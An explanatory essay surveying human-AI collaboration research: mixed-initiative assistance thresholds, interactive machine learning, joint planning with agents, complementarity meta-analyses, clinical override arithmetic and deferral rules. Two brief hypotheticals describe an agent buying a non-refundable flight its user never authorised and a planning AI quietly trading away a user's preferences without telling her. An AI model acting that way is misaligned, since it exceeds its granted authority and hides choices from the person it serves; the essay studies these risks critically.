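Asking gives LookOut a third option. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar, but slower than simply opening a wanted one. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 if the user wants the calendar and 0.7 if not, so that its expected utility is 0.7 + 0.1*p*. The best choice then depends on *p* as follows:

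| Probability | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.20 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Act |

The single threshold at 0.59 has become two, at about 0.38 and 0.78, and LookOut should ask when the probability falls between them. If questions are annoying enough, this range disappears. With utilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for asking, for example, a question is never the best choice, whatever the probability.

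An automated action can come too early even when the user wants it. Horvitz timed how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar, and found that the delay grew with message length and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to wait until the user had probably finished reading.

The rule depends on an accurate probability estimate. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. If only one in ten of a user's emails calls for it, a classifier that still assumes an even split will rate an email at 0.59 when the true probability is about 0.14. LookOut kept learning from each user's behaviour, which could correct the error over time. Horvitz doesn't compare people who used LookOut with people who didn't, so the paper gives stronger support for the rule's logic than for LookOut's usefulness.

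### The rule applied to AI agents

An agent that receives a vague request faces LookOut's choice many times in one task. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent works out how much knowing the answer to a question would improve its decision on average. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the bother to the user. In the calendar example, at a probability of 0.5, the best choice without asking has an expected utility of 0.65. Knowing what the user wanted would raise this to 1, so a question is worth asking if the bother to the user reduces utility by less than 0.35.

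Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned rule for each task, by up to 1.36 points of utility where penalties were high. The score includes a penalty for bothering the user, which a designer would still have to determine for real users. Agents do seem to need such a rule. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave vague requests unresolved.

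Horvitz's rule was safer in LookOut than it would be in an agent that spends money, because a wrong guess by LookOut opened a window that the user could close. If an agent is 99 percent sure that its user wants a non-refundable flight and the fare is about to double, the expected utility of buying may be very high, even though the user never allowed the agent to buy anything.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the rule to four options: staying silent, asking, offering help that the user can reject, and acting. It treats permission as a hard limit that no benefit can outweigh, so the agent first rules out every action the user hasn't authorised and only then compares utilities. It may still ask for permission to buy the ticket. This fills a gap, since authority and consent were not the main concern of earlier mixed-initiative research, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes.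 But the approach works only if the permissions are specific. If a user once allowed an agent to "handle travel", it is unclear whether that covers this flight.

### The person as teacher

People can also share control with a machine while it is learning. In interactive machine learning, a person teaches a model by correcting it repeatedly and sees the effect of each correction almost at once. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University introduced the term in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Their system, Crayons, let designers with no knowledge of machine learning build classifiers that find things such as hands in camera pictures.

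Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, contrast this with the usual way of building such a classifier:

| Step | Older pipeline | Crayons |
|---|---|---|
| Choose features, the measurements the model uses | A programmer tries out combinations, sometimes for months | The program selects from about 175 measurements around each pixel |
| Collect labels | People label a set of examples before training starts | The user paints a few strokes of "skin" and "background" on a picture |
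| Train | May take days | Has to take one to three seconds |
| Check | Engineers test the model and may show the results to an expert | The program colours the whole picture with its guesses |
| Correct | Engineers adjust the model and train it again | The user paints over the mistakes, and the program retrains |
| Deploy | Engineers release the finished model | The user exports the classifier, and can add new pictures if it fails |

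In one example, the user's first few strokes produced a classifier that mistook parts of the hand for background. The user painted more skin, and the classifier then mistook some of the background for skin. One more round of painting largely fixed this.

Fails and Olsen deliberately chose a cruder learning method for Crayons. Searching for the best way to split the data at each step was too slow, so Crayons searched only part of the range of possible splits. Each classifier was a little worse, but the user got it within seconds and could correct it. In the older pipeline, this would have been a bad choice because nobody would have been there to fix the errors.

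Five people tried Crayons on four problems, each of which required 98 percent agreement with pictures that the researchers had labelled pixel by pixel. On average, they needed 5 minutes 20 seconds for the skin problem and 39 seconds for the laser-pointer problem, and nobody took more than seven minutes. People who painted a little before checking the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot.

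The speed is impressive, but the test was easy. The researchers measured agreement on the same pictures that people used to train the classifiers, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers would do on new ones. A laser spot probably covers less than 2 percent of a picture, in which case a classifier that labeled everything as background would have passed.

### What teachers do that designers don't expect

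*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) reviews a decade of research on people who teach machines. It begins with a project that shows why the older pipeline frustrated experts. Machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures and then met with biochemists, who might say that two proteins didn't belong together. The specialists adjusted the program, reran it and arranged another meeting. They eventually wrote new algorithms that let the biochemists try many groupings in one sitting.

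Working closely with a program as it learns can also change the person teaching it. Students used the program Wekinator to build musical instruments that they played by moving, such as by waving an arm in front of a camera. They learned to give clearer examples, and some changed their plans for the instrument to suit what the program could learn. A professional cellist training Wekinator to recognise bowing discovered that her own bowing was less precise than she had thought. A researcher who measured only the accuracy of the final model would miss these changes, and might mistake an improvement in the player for an improvement in the program.

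People also give feedback in ways that a learning algorithm may not allow for. In several experiments, they rewarded a learner more often than they punished it. This can backfire if the algorithm tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In one task, people taught a simulated frog to reach water. Reaching the water ended the lesson and the praise, so such an algorithm could learn to avoid the water. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone fixed this by designing an algorithm around the way people teach.

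In active learning, the machine chooses which examples the person labels. A model can often reach a given accuracy with fewer labels this way, which suits a company that pays people to label data. In Crayons, the user decides where to paint, although *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from the same university, later added active learning to suggest which pixels to label.

When Maya Cakmak and colleagues had volunteers teach a robot by example, those who faced a constant stream of questions from it found the exchange unbalanced and annoying. Some said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. In Horvitz's terms, the robot asked questions without accounting for the burden on its teacher.

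The researchers then tried two compromises. In one, the robot asked only under certain conditions, such as when the teacher's own examples weren't very useful. In the other, it asked only after the teacher said "do you have any questions?" Both versions learned as fast as the robot that asked constantly, and people liked them better. Of the two, they preferred the one that waited for an invitation, which shares the initiative by letting the teacher decide when the robot asks questions while the robot chooses what to ask about.

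### Writing a plan together

Users and AI agents now do much of their sharing of control before the work starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user and the agent write a plan together. Suppose an employee asks the agent to book a shuttle to work. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then lists the steps in plain language, and the employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point. The agent carries out the plan only after the employee accepts it.

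Either side can still interrupt after that. The employee can take over the agent's web browser to choose a different seat, then let it continue. The agent can ask for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording by trial and error because they had no record of when an interruption would have been right. Researchers who study deferral, in which a rule sends whole cases to a person or a machine, can instead learn from past cases with known answers.

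To test the design, the team gave the system 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculation. Another language model played the user. The results were:

| | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user based on a stronger model | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user who had extra information about each task | 51.9% |

The agent asked the well-informed user for help in only 10 percent of tasks, so a little help seems to have a large effect. But this user had a human-written plan for each task and inadvertently revealed the answer in up to 6 percent of them. The user also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, when the agent had none. Some of the gain therefore came from a second model answering the question. Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users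 can step in at any time. But real users can also be distracted or wrong, so the true value could be lower.

Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They often edited the plans to add preferences, and many wanted to keep changing them while the agent worked. When the agent failed to adapt, one participant complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Several wanted more questions when a task was vague, which suggests that the agent's instruction to ask only as a last resort was too strict. Most found the system easy to use, but only 41.7 percent agreed that they would like to use it frequently.

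It is less clear whether joint planning improves the result. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with two versions of an Excel agent. One started work immediately, and the other first asked questions and wrote an editable plan of up to seven steps. If the user skipped a question, the agent stated its assumption in the plan. People preferred the planning version and made fewer changes afterwards, but the finished workbooks were no better. Planning seems to have moved the user's effort from correcting a draft to answering questions. That is still worthwhile if the agent's work is slow or hard to undo, since a mistake in a plan is easy to fix.

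Programmers have more reason to plan in detail. Felder and colleagues built an interface that separates a coding agent's plan into parts, so that a developer can challenge one assumption or add a test that the finished code must pass. In a trial, 16 developers felt more in control with this interface than with the ordinary planning features of Claude Code and Codex, but they took longer to review the plans.

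A plan can also look sound because it omits something important. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that couldn't be carried out because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Nothing in the plan would have led a reader to look there. Six of the ten developers they interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply let them through. Extra chances to intervene don't necessarily help such readers. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) cites evidence that editing plans and supervising each step can correct errors but also add to the mental burden.

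### When the AI calls on the person

In all these designs the person gives the machine a job and the machine may ask for help. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. An AI agent usually has a list of tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, with a description of what each can do and when to use it. *Human Tool* adds the user to that list. The AI runs the project and calls on the person when it needs something from them.

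The description of the person comes from a questionnaire and covers their abilities, what they know and what they have authority to decide. In one sample profile, a traveller called Alice leaves most decisions to the AI but makes the major ones herself. The AI breaks the goal into smaller tasks and labels each one as its own or the user's. It might look up flights by itself, then ask Alice whether she would pay more for a better hotel.

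Tang and colleagues tested the design with 32 people, half planning trips and half outlining stories. Everyone did one task with Human Tool and a similar one with an ordinary chat assistant, which they had to direct themselves. Both systems used GPT-4o. Travel plans made with Human Tool scored 86.7 percent for meeting requirements such as the budget, against 72.7 percent with the chat assistant. Independent readers preferred the Human Tool stories in 61 percent of comparisons and the chat assistant stories in 37 percent. Writers also reported less mental effort with Human Tool, as did travel planners, though the reduction for travel planners was not statistically significant.

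These improvements are large, but putting the AI in charge may not have caused them. Human Tool also had the user's profile, a method for breaking down tasks, and detailed instructions on how to question and encourage people. A chat assistant with the same profile and a good checklist might have done as well with the user in charge. The researchers also didn't have the AI plan trips alone, so the experiment can't show how much the person's answers contributed.

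The design can also let the AI set some of the goals. Alice chooses the overall aim, say three days in Newark for $1,200, but the AI decides which of the smaller choices to put to her. Suppose it considers only price when choosing her flight and books the cheapest, which leaves at six in the morning. The plan meets the budget and passes every check, but the AI has decided for Alice that saving $40 matters more than sleeping longer, and she never learns that she had the choice.

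Tang and colleagues reply that people remain "the ultimate locus of value", because the system's success still depends on whether they find the result useful and satisfying and feel that it is theirs. This addresses whose interests the system serves, but not who decides. A system can serve people's interests while making the decisions itself, as a travel agent does when planning a holiday entirely for a client's benefit.

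The reply is weakest for people who don't yet know what they want. Alice's profile says that she is often unsure of her preferences, so she may form them while she plans, as the Wekinator students did when they changed the instruments they were building. The AI's questions will then influence what she comes to want, and a high score for the finished trip wouldn't reveal this. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, argues more broadly that a finished product can't fully show how a collaboration developed or how the participants adapted to each other.

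Some participants did feel "carried along" by the AI's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding brief checkpoints. A checkpoint would help Alice more if it listed the choices the AI was making without her and let her take them back, much as LookOut's users could set their own thresholds. But she would have to read the list, and each choice she took back would restore some of the coordinating work that Human Tool had spared her.

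## Complementarity: when the pair beats both of its members

Complementarity, sometimes called synergy, means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it. A study that never tests the AI alone, like the Human Tool experiment, can show at most augmentation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction for each item and then made their own decision. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. The AI helped people with both tasks, but only the bird task showed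 complementarity. For the hotel reviews, using the AI's predictions unchanged would have been more accurate.

Augmentation is still a sensible goal where the law requires a person to decide. But when an organisation is free to choose, accuracy is a reason to pay for both a person and an AI only if the pair is more accurate than either alone.

### What happens when the two disagree

Suppose a doctor makes a yes-or-no diagnosis, sees the AI's diagnosis and then gives a final answer, never changing an answer on which the two agree. When they disagree, the doctor either overrides the AI by keeping the first answer or adopts the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the pair beats the AI if and only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones, and beats the doctor if and only if right adoptions outnumber wrong ones.

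Take 1,000 cases in which the AI is right on 850 and the doctor on 800, and their errors are independent:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 680 | 170 |
| AI wrong | 120 | 30 |

The pair will get the 680 right and the 30 wrong, so its score depends on the other 290, where only one of them is right. A doctor who could always tell which one was right would get 970 right in total.

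Now suppose the doctor adopts the AI's answer in 80 percent of the 170 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 50 percent of the 120 cases where only the doctor is right. The pair gets 680 + 136 + 60 = 876 cases right. That is 26 more than the AI alone, because the doctor overrides the AI correctly 60 times and wrongly 34 times. It is also 76 more than the doctor alone, because the doctor switches to the AI's answer correctly 136 times and wrongly 60 times.

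If both rates are 50 percent, the doctor does no better than chance at choosing between the two answers when they disagree, and the pair gets 680 + 85 + 60 = 825 right. That is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone, because 85 wrong overrides outweigh 60 right ones.

Trusting the AI more would not solve the problem. If the doctor follows it in a share *f* of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the pair gets 800 + 50*f* right, which is at most 850. To beat the AI, the doctor has to follow it sufficiently more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A doctor who keeps their own answer in half of the 120 cases where only they are right must adopt the AI's answer in more than 110 of the 170 where only the AI is right, or about 65 percent.

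Complementarity becomes harder if the same cases mislead both of them. Suppose that the doctor and the AI are as accurate as before, but are both wrong on 120 cases instead of 30:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 770 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 30 | 120 |

With the same rates of 80 and 50 percent, the pair now gets 770 + 64 + 15 = 849, one fewer than the AI alone. With 50 and 50 percent it gets 825 again, and even a doctor who always knew whom to believe would get only 880. The doctor is as good at medicine and at judging the AI as before, but the AI is now right in 73 percent of their disagreements, up from 59 percent, so overriding it is less likely to be correct.

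The way people work can also increase the overlap between their errors and the AI's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), which includes error correlation in its analysis, cites 2011 research showing that social influence makes a group's answers less diverse and can make the group less accurate. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before examining the patient may likewise share its mistakes.

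### Overrides in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted how often clinicians overrode or adopted an AI's output in seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. The clinician and AI together did better than either alone in only three studies.

In one case where the pair failed to beat both of its members, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries from MRI scans with help from an AI. Alone, the radiologists were right 76 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. Together, they were right 77 percent of the time. The radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

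Campagner and colleagues attribute failures like this to a "dominance trap", in which an AI's large advantage discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest a different explanation. When only the radiologist was right, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223 cases, so the AI hardly discouraged correction. But when only the AI was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284 cases. In the other three failures, clinicians kept about 85 percent of their right answers and roughly 60 to 65 percent of their wrong ones. They lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made them more reluctant to change their minds.

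The largest gain came from a study of spinal X-rays, in which orthopaedists scored 79 percent, the AI 78 percent and the pair 88 percent. The study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so it is weak evidence of how large such gains usually are. The doctors also broke the rule about keeping answers they shared with the AI. They changed ten shared wrong answers to right ones and 16 shared right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of six. In general, the pair beats the AI if right overrides outnumber wrong ones by more than this loss, and beats the person if right adoptions of the AI's answers outnumber wrong ones by more than this loss. Here the differences were 36 for overrides and 33 for adoptions.

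A pair can have good reason to abandon an answer that both members share. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI, using separate evidence, each flag 70 percent of patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. A flag from only one raises the probability of disease to 6.5 percent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient, it rises to 83 percent. Each alone would have advised against treatment, but their combined evidence gives them good reason to treat. They would miss this if they shared only their recommendations and not the strength of their evidence.

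### The average result

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare accuracy, quality and other measures, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the pairs showed augmentation, doing better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did not show complementarity, because they did worse than whichever member was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

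The pair beat both members when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI's advice.

Part of the pattern may simply reflect who made the final decision, which was a person in more than 95 percent of the systems. If people mostly keep their own answers, the pair's score stays close to theirs. A modest improvement over the person's score is then enough to beat both members when the person is ahead, but not when the AI is. The radiologists in the knee study improved by about one point, which would have counted as complementarity if the AI had scored 75 percent instead of 80.

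The type of task also mattered. The average *g* was −0.27 when people chose between set options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure came from only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues thought creative work with generative AI was an especially promising area to study.

Two years later they had far more evidence about generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep updating the results as new studies appear. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review:

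| | Results | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Pair against the better of the two | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Generative AI has therefore not changed the basic finding. The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that pairs are getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the experiments are different. The new figure is −0.20 when eight outliers among the 54 experiments are excluded.

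The second row has few results because fewer than one in ten came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can't detect complementarity. The experiments that did measure the AI alone may also be unusual. When the human and the AI are about equally good, the comparison is slightly too strict, because the higher of their two measured scores is probably partly due to luck. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems it covers are probably well behind those of late 2026.

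Using AI agents to conduct the review could introduce errors, so Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check further samples of 30. Its judgments matched 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers call their checks a sanity test and want larger independent ones.

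The most useful new finding for designers is that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, compared with both the person alone (p = 0.005) and the better member (p = 0.031). In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show an effect. But the researchers tested many characteristics separately without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is only suggestive. Tasks that divide neatly may also suit pairs for other reasons. An experiment could settle this by giving the same task to pairs who divide it and pairs in which both members attempt all of it.

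### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

People in these experiments often had little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice, and participants got no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

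Berger and colleagues compared results with and without feedback, again measuring the pair against its better member:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

This pattern is plausible because an explanation may make a wrong answer sound convincing, but someone who keeps learning the outcome can discover which explanations to distrust. However, the bottom-right figure comes from only 24 results, and its 95 percent credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues found an effect in the same direction after accounting for each characteristic in the original review, but they still describe the evidence as correlational.

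In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information about its performance. Following a better AI more often brings the pair's score closer to the AI's, but not necessarily above it. To beat the AI, people have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

### Groups of doctors and models

A formula can also combine the pair's answers, so the person doesn't have to judge whom to trust. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 2,133 written medical cases, using 40,762 sets of diagnoses that doctors had submitted to an online platform. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

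The formula gives a diagnosis one point if a doctor or model ranks it first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. It multiplies these points by a weight based on how accurate that doctor or model is, then adds up the results for each diagnosis. The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. They gave each model its own weight but used one weight for all doctors, because many doctors had diagnosed only a few cases.

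Suppose a model has a weight of 1.2 and each of two doctors has a weight of 1, and a diagnosis listed second gets half the weight. The model lists heart failure and then a blood clot in the lung. One doctor lists pneumonia and then a clot, and the other lists asthma and then a clot. Heart failure gets 1.2 points, and pneumonia and asthma get 1 each. The clot gets 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.6, so it becomes the group's first choice even though no member ranked it first.

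One doctor and one model together did better than either alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors also helped more than adding another doctor. Combining them helped because doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model. When both put a wrong diagnosis first, they often chose different ones. Since there are thousands of possible diseases, wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses, so combining answers favors the correct one.

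A 2024 randomised trial that let doctors use a model as they saw fit had a much less encouraging result. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, 50 doctors worked through written cases, half with a language model and half without. Those with the model scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

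The two studies used different cases and scoring, so the contrast doesn't prove that the formula caused the difference in results. But it fits the earlier arithmetic. The formula received the doctor's answer and the model's answer separately and weighted each by past accuracy, while the doctors in the trial had to decide for themselves how much weight to give the model's answer. The contrast also fits Meehl's argument that experts could supply information as long as a rule combined it.

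Zöller and colleagues consider their gains an upper bound on what hospitals can expect, because the platform's editors may have left out very easy and very common cases. Adding a doctor would also probably help less with today's models, since doctors improved the weakest model most and the strongest least. A hospital that gives the group's list to a doctor for a final decision brings back the original problem, because the doctor may not know when to follow the list.

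### Counting the same evidence twice

People may misuse an AI's advice even if they know how accurate it is. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 70 percent chance of disease, and the AI also says 70 percent. If the two used separate evidence, the combined probability would be about 84 percent. If the AI based its estimate on the same shadow, its estimate adds no information, and the doctor should stay at 70 percent because moving to 84 would count the shadow twice.

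Amin and colleagues account for this mistake in a model of when AI helps. The benefit to a person is the value of the AI's information beyond what the person already knows, minus the loss from using it badly. An AI with good information can therefore make decisions worse if the loss exceeds that value.

They treat the world as a large collection of clues. The person sees some and the AI sees some, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the doctor has seen six of them, λ is 0.6. The task is to estimate a number, and the score is the average squared error. Let *k* be the strength of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* the strength of the person's evidence and *a* the strength of the AI's, all measured as precision (the reciprocal of variance). The errors are:

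Person alone: 1/(k + h)

AI alone: 1/(k + a)

Person with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = k + h + a

The last formula describes someone who knows how good both sources are but treats them as independent. Its second term is the loss due to the overlap. If λ is zero, the sources are independent and there is no such loss.

In the next table, *k* and *h* are 1 and λ is 0.6. The last column shows the error of an ideal user, who knows how the two sources overlap and allows for it.

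| Strength of the AI's evidence (*a*) | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

With the weak AI, the person does best alone. When the AI is as good as the person, the pair beats both. When it is half as good again, the AI does best alone. This is one of three patterns that Amin and colleagues derive for an AI that gradually improves:

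- **Low overlap (λ below 0.5):** Even a weak AI helps. The pair is best until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone.
- **Intermediate overlap:** A weak AI harms the person's decisions, a better one produces complementarity, and a still better one should work alone.
- **High overlap:** The pair is never best. The person should decide alone until the AI is more accurate, and then the AI should.

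High overlap begins at 1/2 + h/(2(k + h)), or 0.75 in this example. This limit is higher when the person knows more relative to what everyone knew beforehand.

### The radiology experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023) provides the best evidence of double-counting by experts. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both. The AI had trained on 224,316 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

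The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its estimate and the radiologist's would have been better still, so the radiologists had something to add. Clinical histories improved the radiologists' estimates by about 4 percent. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not improve them on average.

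Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. With the AI's help, radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was unsure. The help also improved their performance when they had been unsure themselves, and worsened it when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 where an ideal user would give it 1. They also treated it as independent of what they had seen on the same X-ray. Underweighting alone couldn't have made them worse, because even a small move in the right direction would have brought them closer to the right answer, but counting the same evidence twice can move them in the wrong direction.

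Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30 percent chance of having it. A radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow might have expected an estimate of 60 percent, so 30 percent should be reassuring, even though it looks like evidence of disease on its own. In the experiment, when the AI's estimate was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, while an ideal user would have lowered them.

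The experiment supports Amin and colleagues' mechanism better than it supports their exact formula, which assumes that people give the AI its full weight. The AI it tested dates from 2019 and could read only images. The five specialists who set the standard could be wrong, although the results hardly changed when the researchers set it in other ways. Radiologists varied a great deal, and 48 percent of them did improve with the AI's help.

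### Does automation win in the end?

In all three of Amin and colleagues' patterns, the AI eventually does best alone. Their conclusion that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" depends on AI continuing to improve and people not getting better at using it, and both conditions are open to doubt.

First, an AI can improve only as far as its information allows. Suppose the overlap is 0.1, with *k* and *h* still equal to 1. The AI then outperforms the pair only once its evidence is about 5.7 times as strong as the person's. If all the evidence it could ever obtain is only four times as strong, the pair stays ahead however much the AI improves. Amin and colleagues include such a limit in their model, but they don't account for it in their conclusion about automation.

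The limit may not last, however. The AI in the radiology experiment lacked clinical histories because privacy rules and practical difficulties made them hard to collect for training, but a hospital could give a newer system access to them. Their information would then overlap more, and the radiologist would have less that the AI lacked. The person's contribution is safer where the evidence is hard to record, such as how a patient reacts when a doctor presses on the abdomen.

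The second condition is that people continue to double-count. In this model, an ideal user paired with the AI is never less accurate than the AI alone, so automation is more accurate than the pair only because people make mistakes. But in the bottom row of the table above, the ideal user's error is less than 1 percent below the AI's, and a hospital might reasonably decide that such a small gain doesn't justify the cost of a radiologist's time.

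Amin and colleagues leave learning to future research. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that learning could help, but that depends on people finding out whether they or the AI were right. A programmer can run a test within seconds, but a radiologist may never get a definitive answer, and in the experiment the radiologists' accuracy showed no sign of changing as they worked through the cases. The AI also changes while people are learning about it. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and others, which found that an update can make an AI more accurate but the team worse, because people start to rely on the AI too much.

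Developers could also reduce the overlap by training an AI to predict what the person is likely to miss. Such an AI might score worse alone than one trained on the whole task and still be a better partner. Training it would require records of what people decided without its help, which become harder to collect once everyone uses AI.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists used the AI's estimates, most patients should go either to a radiologist without those estimates or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. If the radiologists had combined the estimates with their own evidence correctly, many more patients would have been better off with the pair.

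## Deferral: deciding case by case who decides

A deferral rule sends each case to either the machine or a person, and whichever receives the case decides it alone. Dividing patients between radiologists and the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues' results support, is one example. At the bank, a program might decide 80 of the day's 100 loan applications and pass the other 20 to an officer without showing what it would have decided.

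With advice, by contrast, the person and the program both judge the same case and somebody has to combine their answers, which Campagner and colleagues call "judgment integration". Deferral removes that step, so the program's wrong answers can't mislead the officer. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to prefer deferral. The drawback is that the officer can't correct a mistake in the 80 applications that never arrive. Deferral also differs from an assistant asking a question mid-task, because the assistant keeps the job after the user answers. Designers can combine deferral with advice, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) does so by advising the experts who receive the cases.

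### Why uncertainty is not enough

The simplest rule is for the machine to hand a case to a person when its confidence is low. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied programs that may decline to answer, an approach called rejection learning. Such a program might answer only when its confidence is at least 90 percent.

This rule takes no account of how good the person is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that detects skin cancer and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. It passes them to a doctor, who is even worse at recognising them. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups:

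| | Patients | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moles | 700 | 3% | 5% |
| Moles that have changed since the last visit | 200 | 10% | 4% |
| Possible melanomas without pigment | 100 | 30% | 40% |

The model alone makes 71 mistakes and the doctor alone makes 83. If the model hands the doctor the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest, the total is 81, which is worse than leaving everything to the model. If it hands over the changed moles instead, the total falls to 59. The doctor is better at those because the patient's record shows what the mole used to look like, while the model has only today's photograph.

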